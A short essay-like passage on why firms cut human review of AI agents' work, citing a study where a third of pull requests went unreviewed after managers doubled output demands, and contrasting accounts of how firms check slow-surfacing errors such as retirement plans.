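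A firm that stops checking a system's work because it considers the system reliable should first measure its error rate, and should resume checking when a new model performs worse. At the software company He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of pull requests no longer got human review after managers had asked for twice the output. That order of events suggests that the volume of work, rather than a measured fall in errors, drove at least part of the change.

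The two accounts differ most clearly about mistakes that take a long time to surface. Suppose one agent answers questions about parcels and also draws up retirement plans. A wrong answer about a parcel leads to a complaint within days, while a bad plan may go unnoticed for 20 years. If the market rewards reliability, firms will check the retirement plans more carefully, because errors in them cost much more. Catalini's model predicts that many firms will check the plans less, because checking them costs more and somebody else will probably pay for the mistakes.
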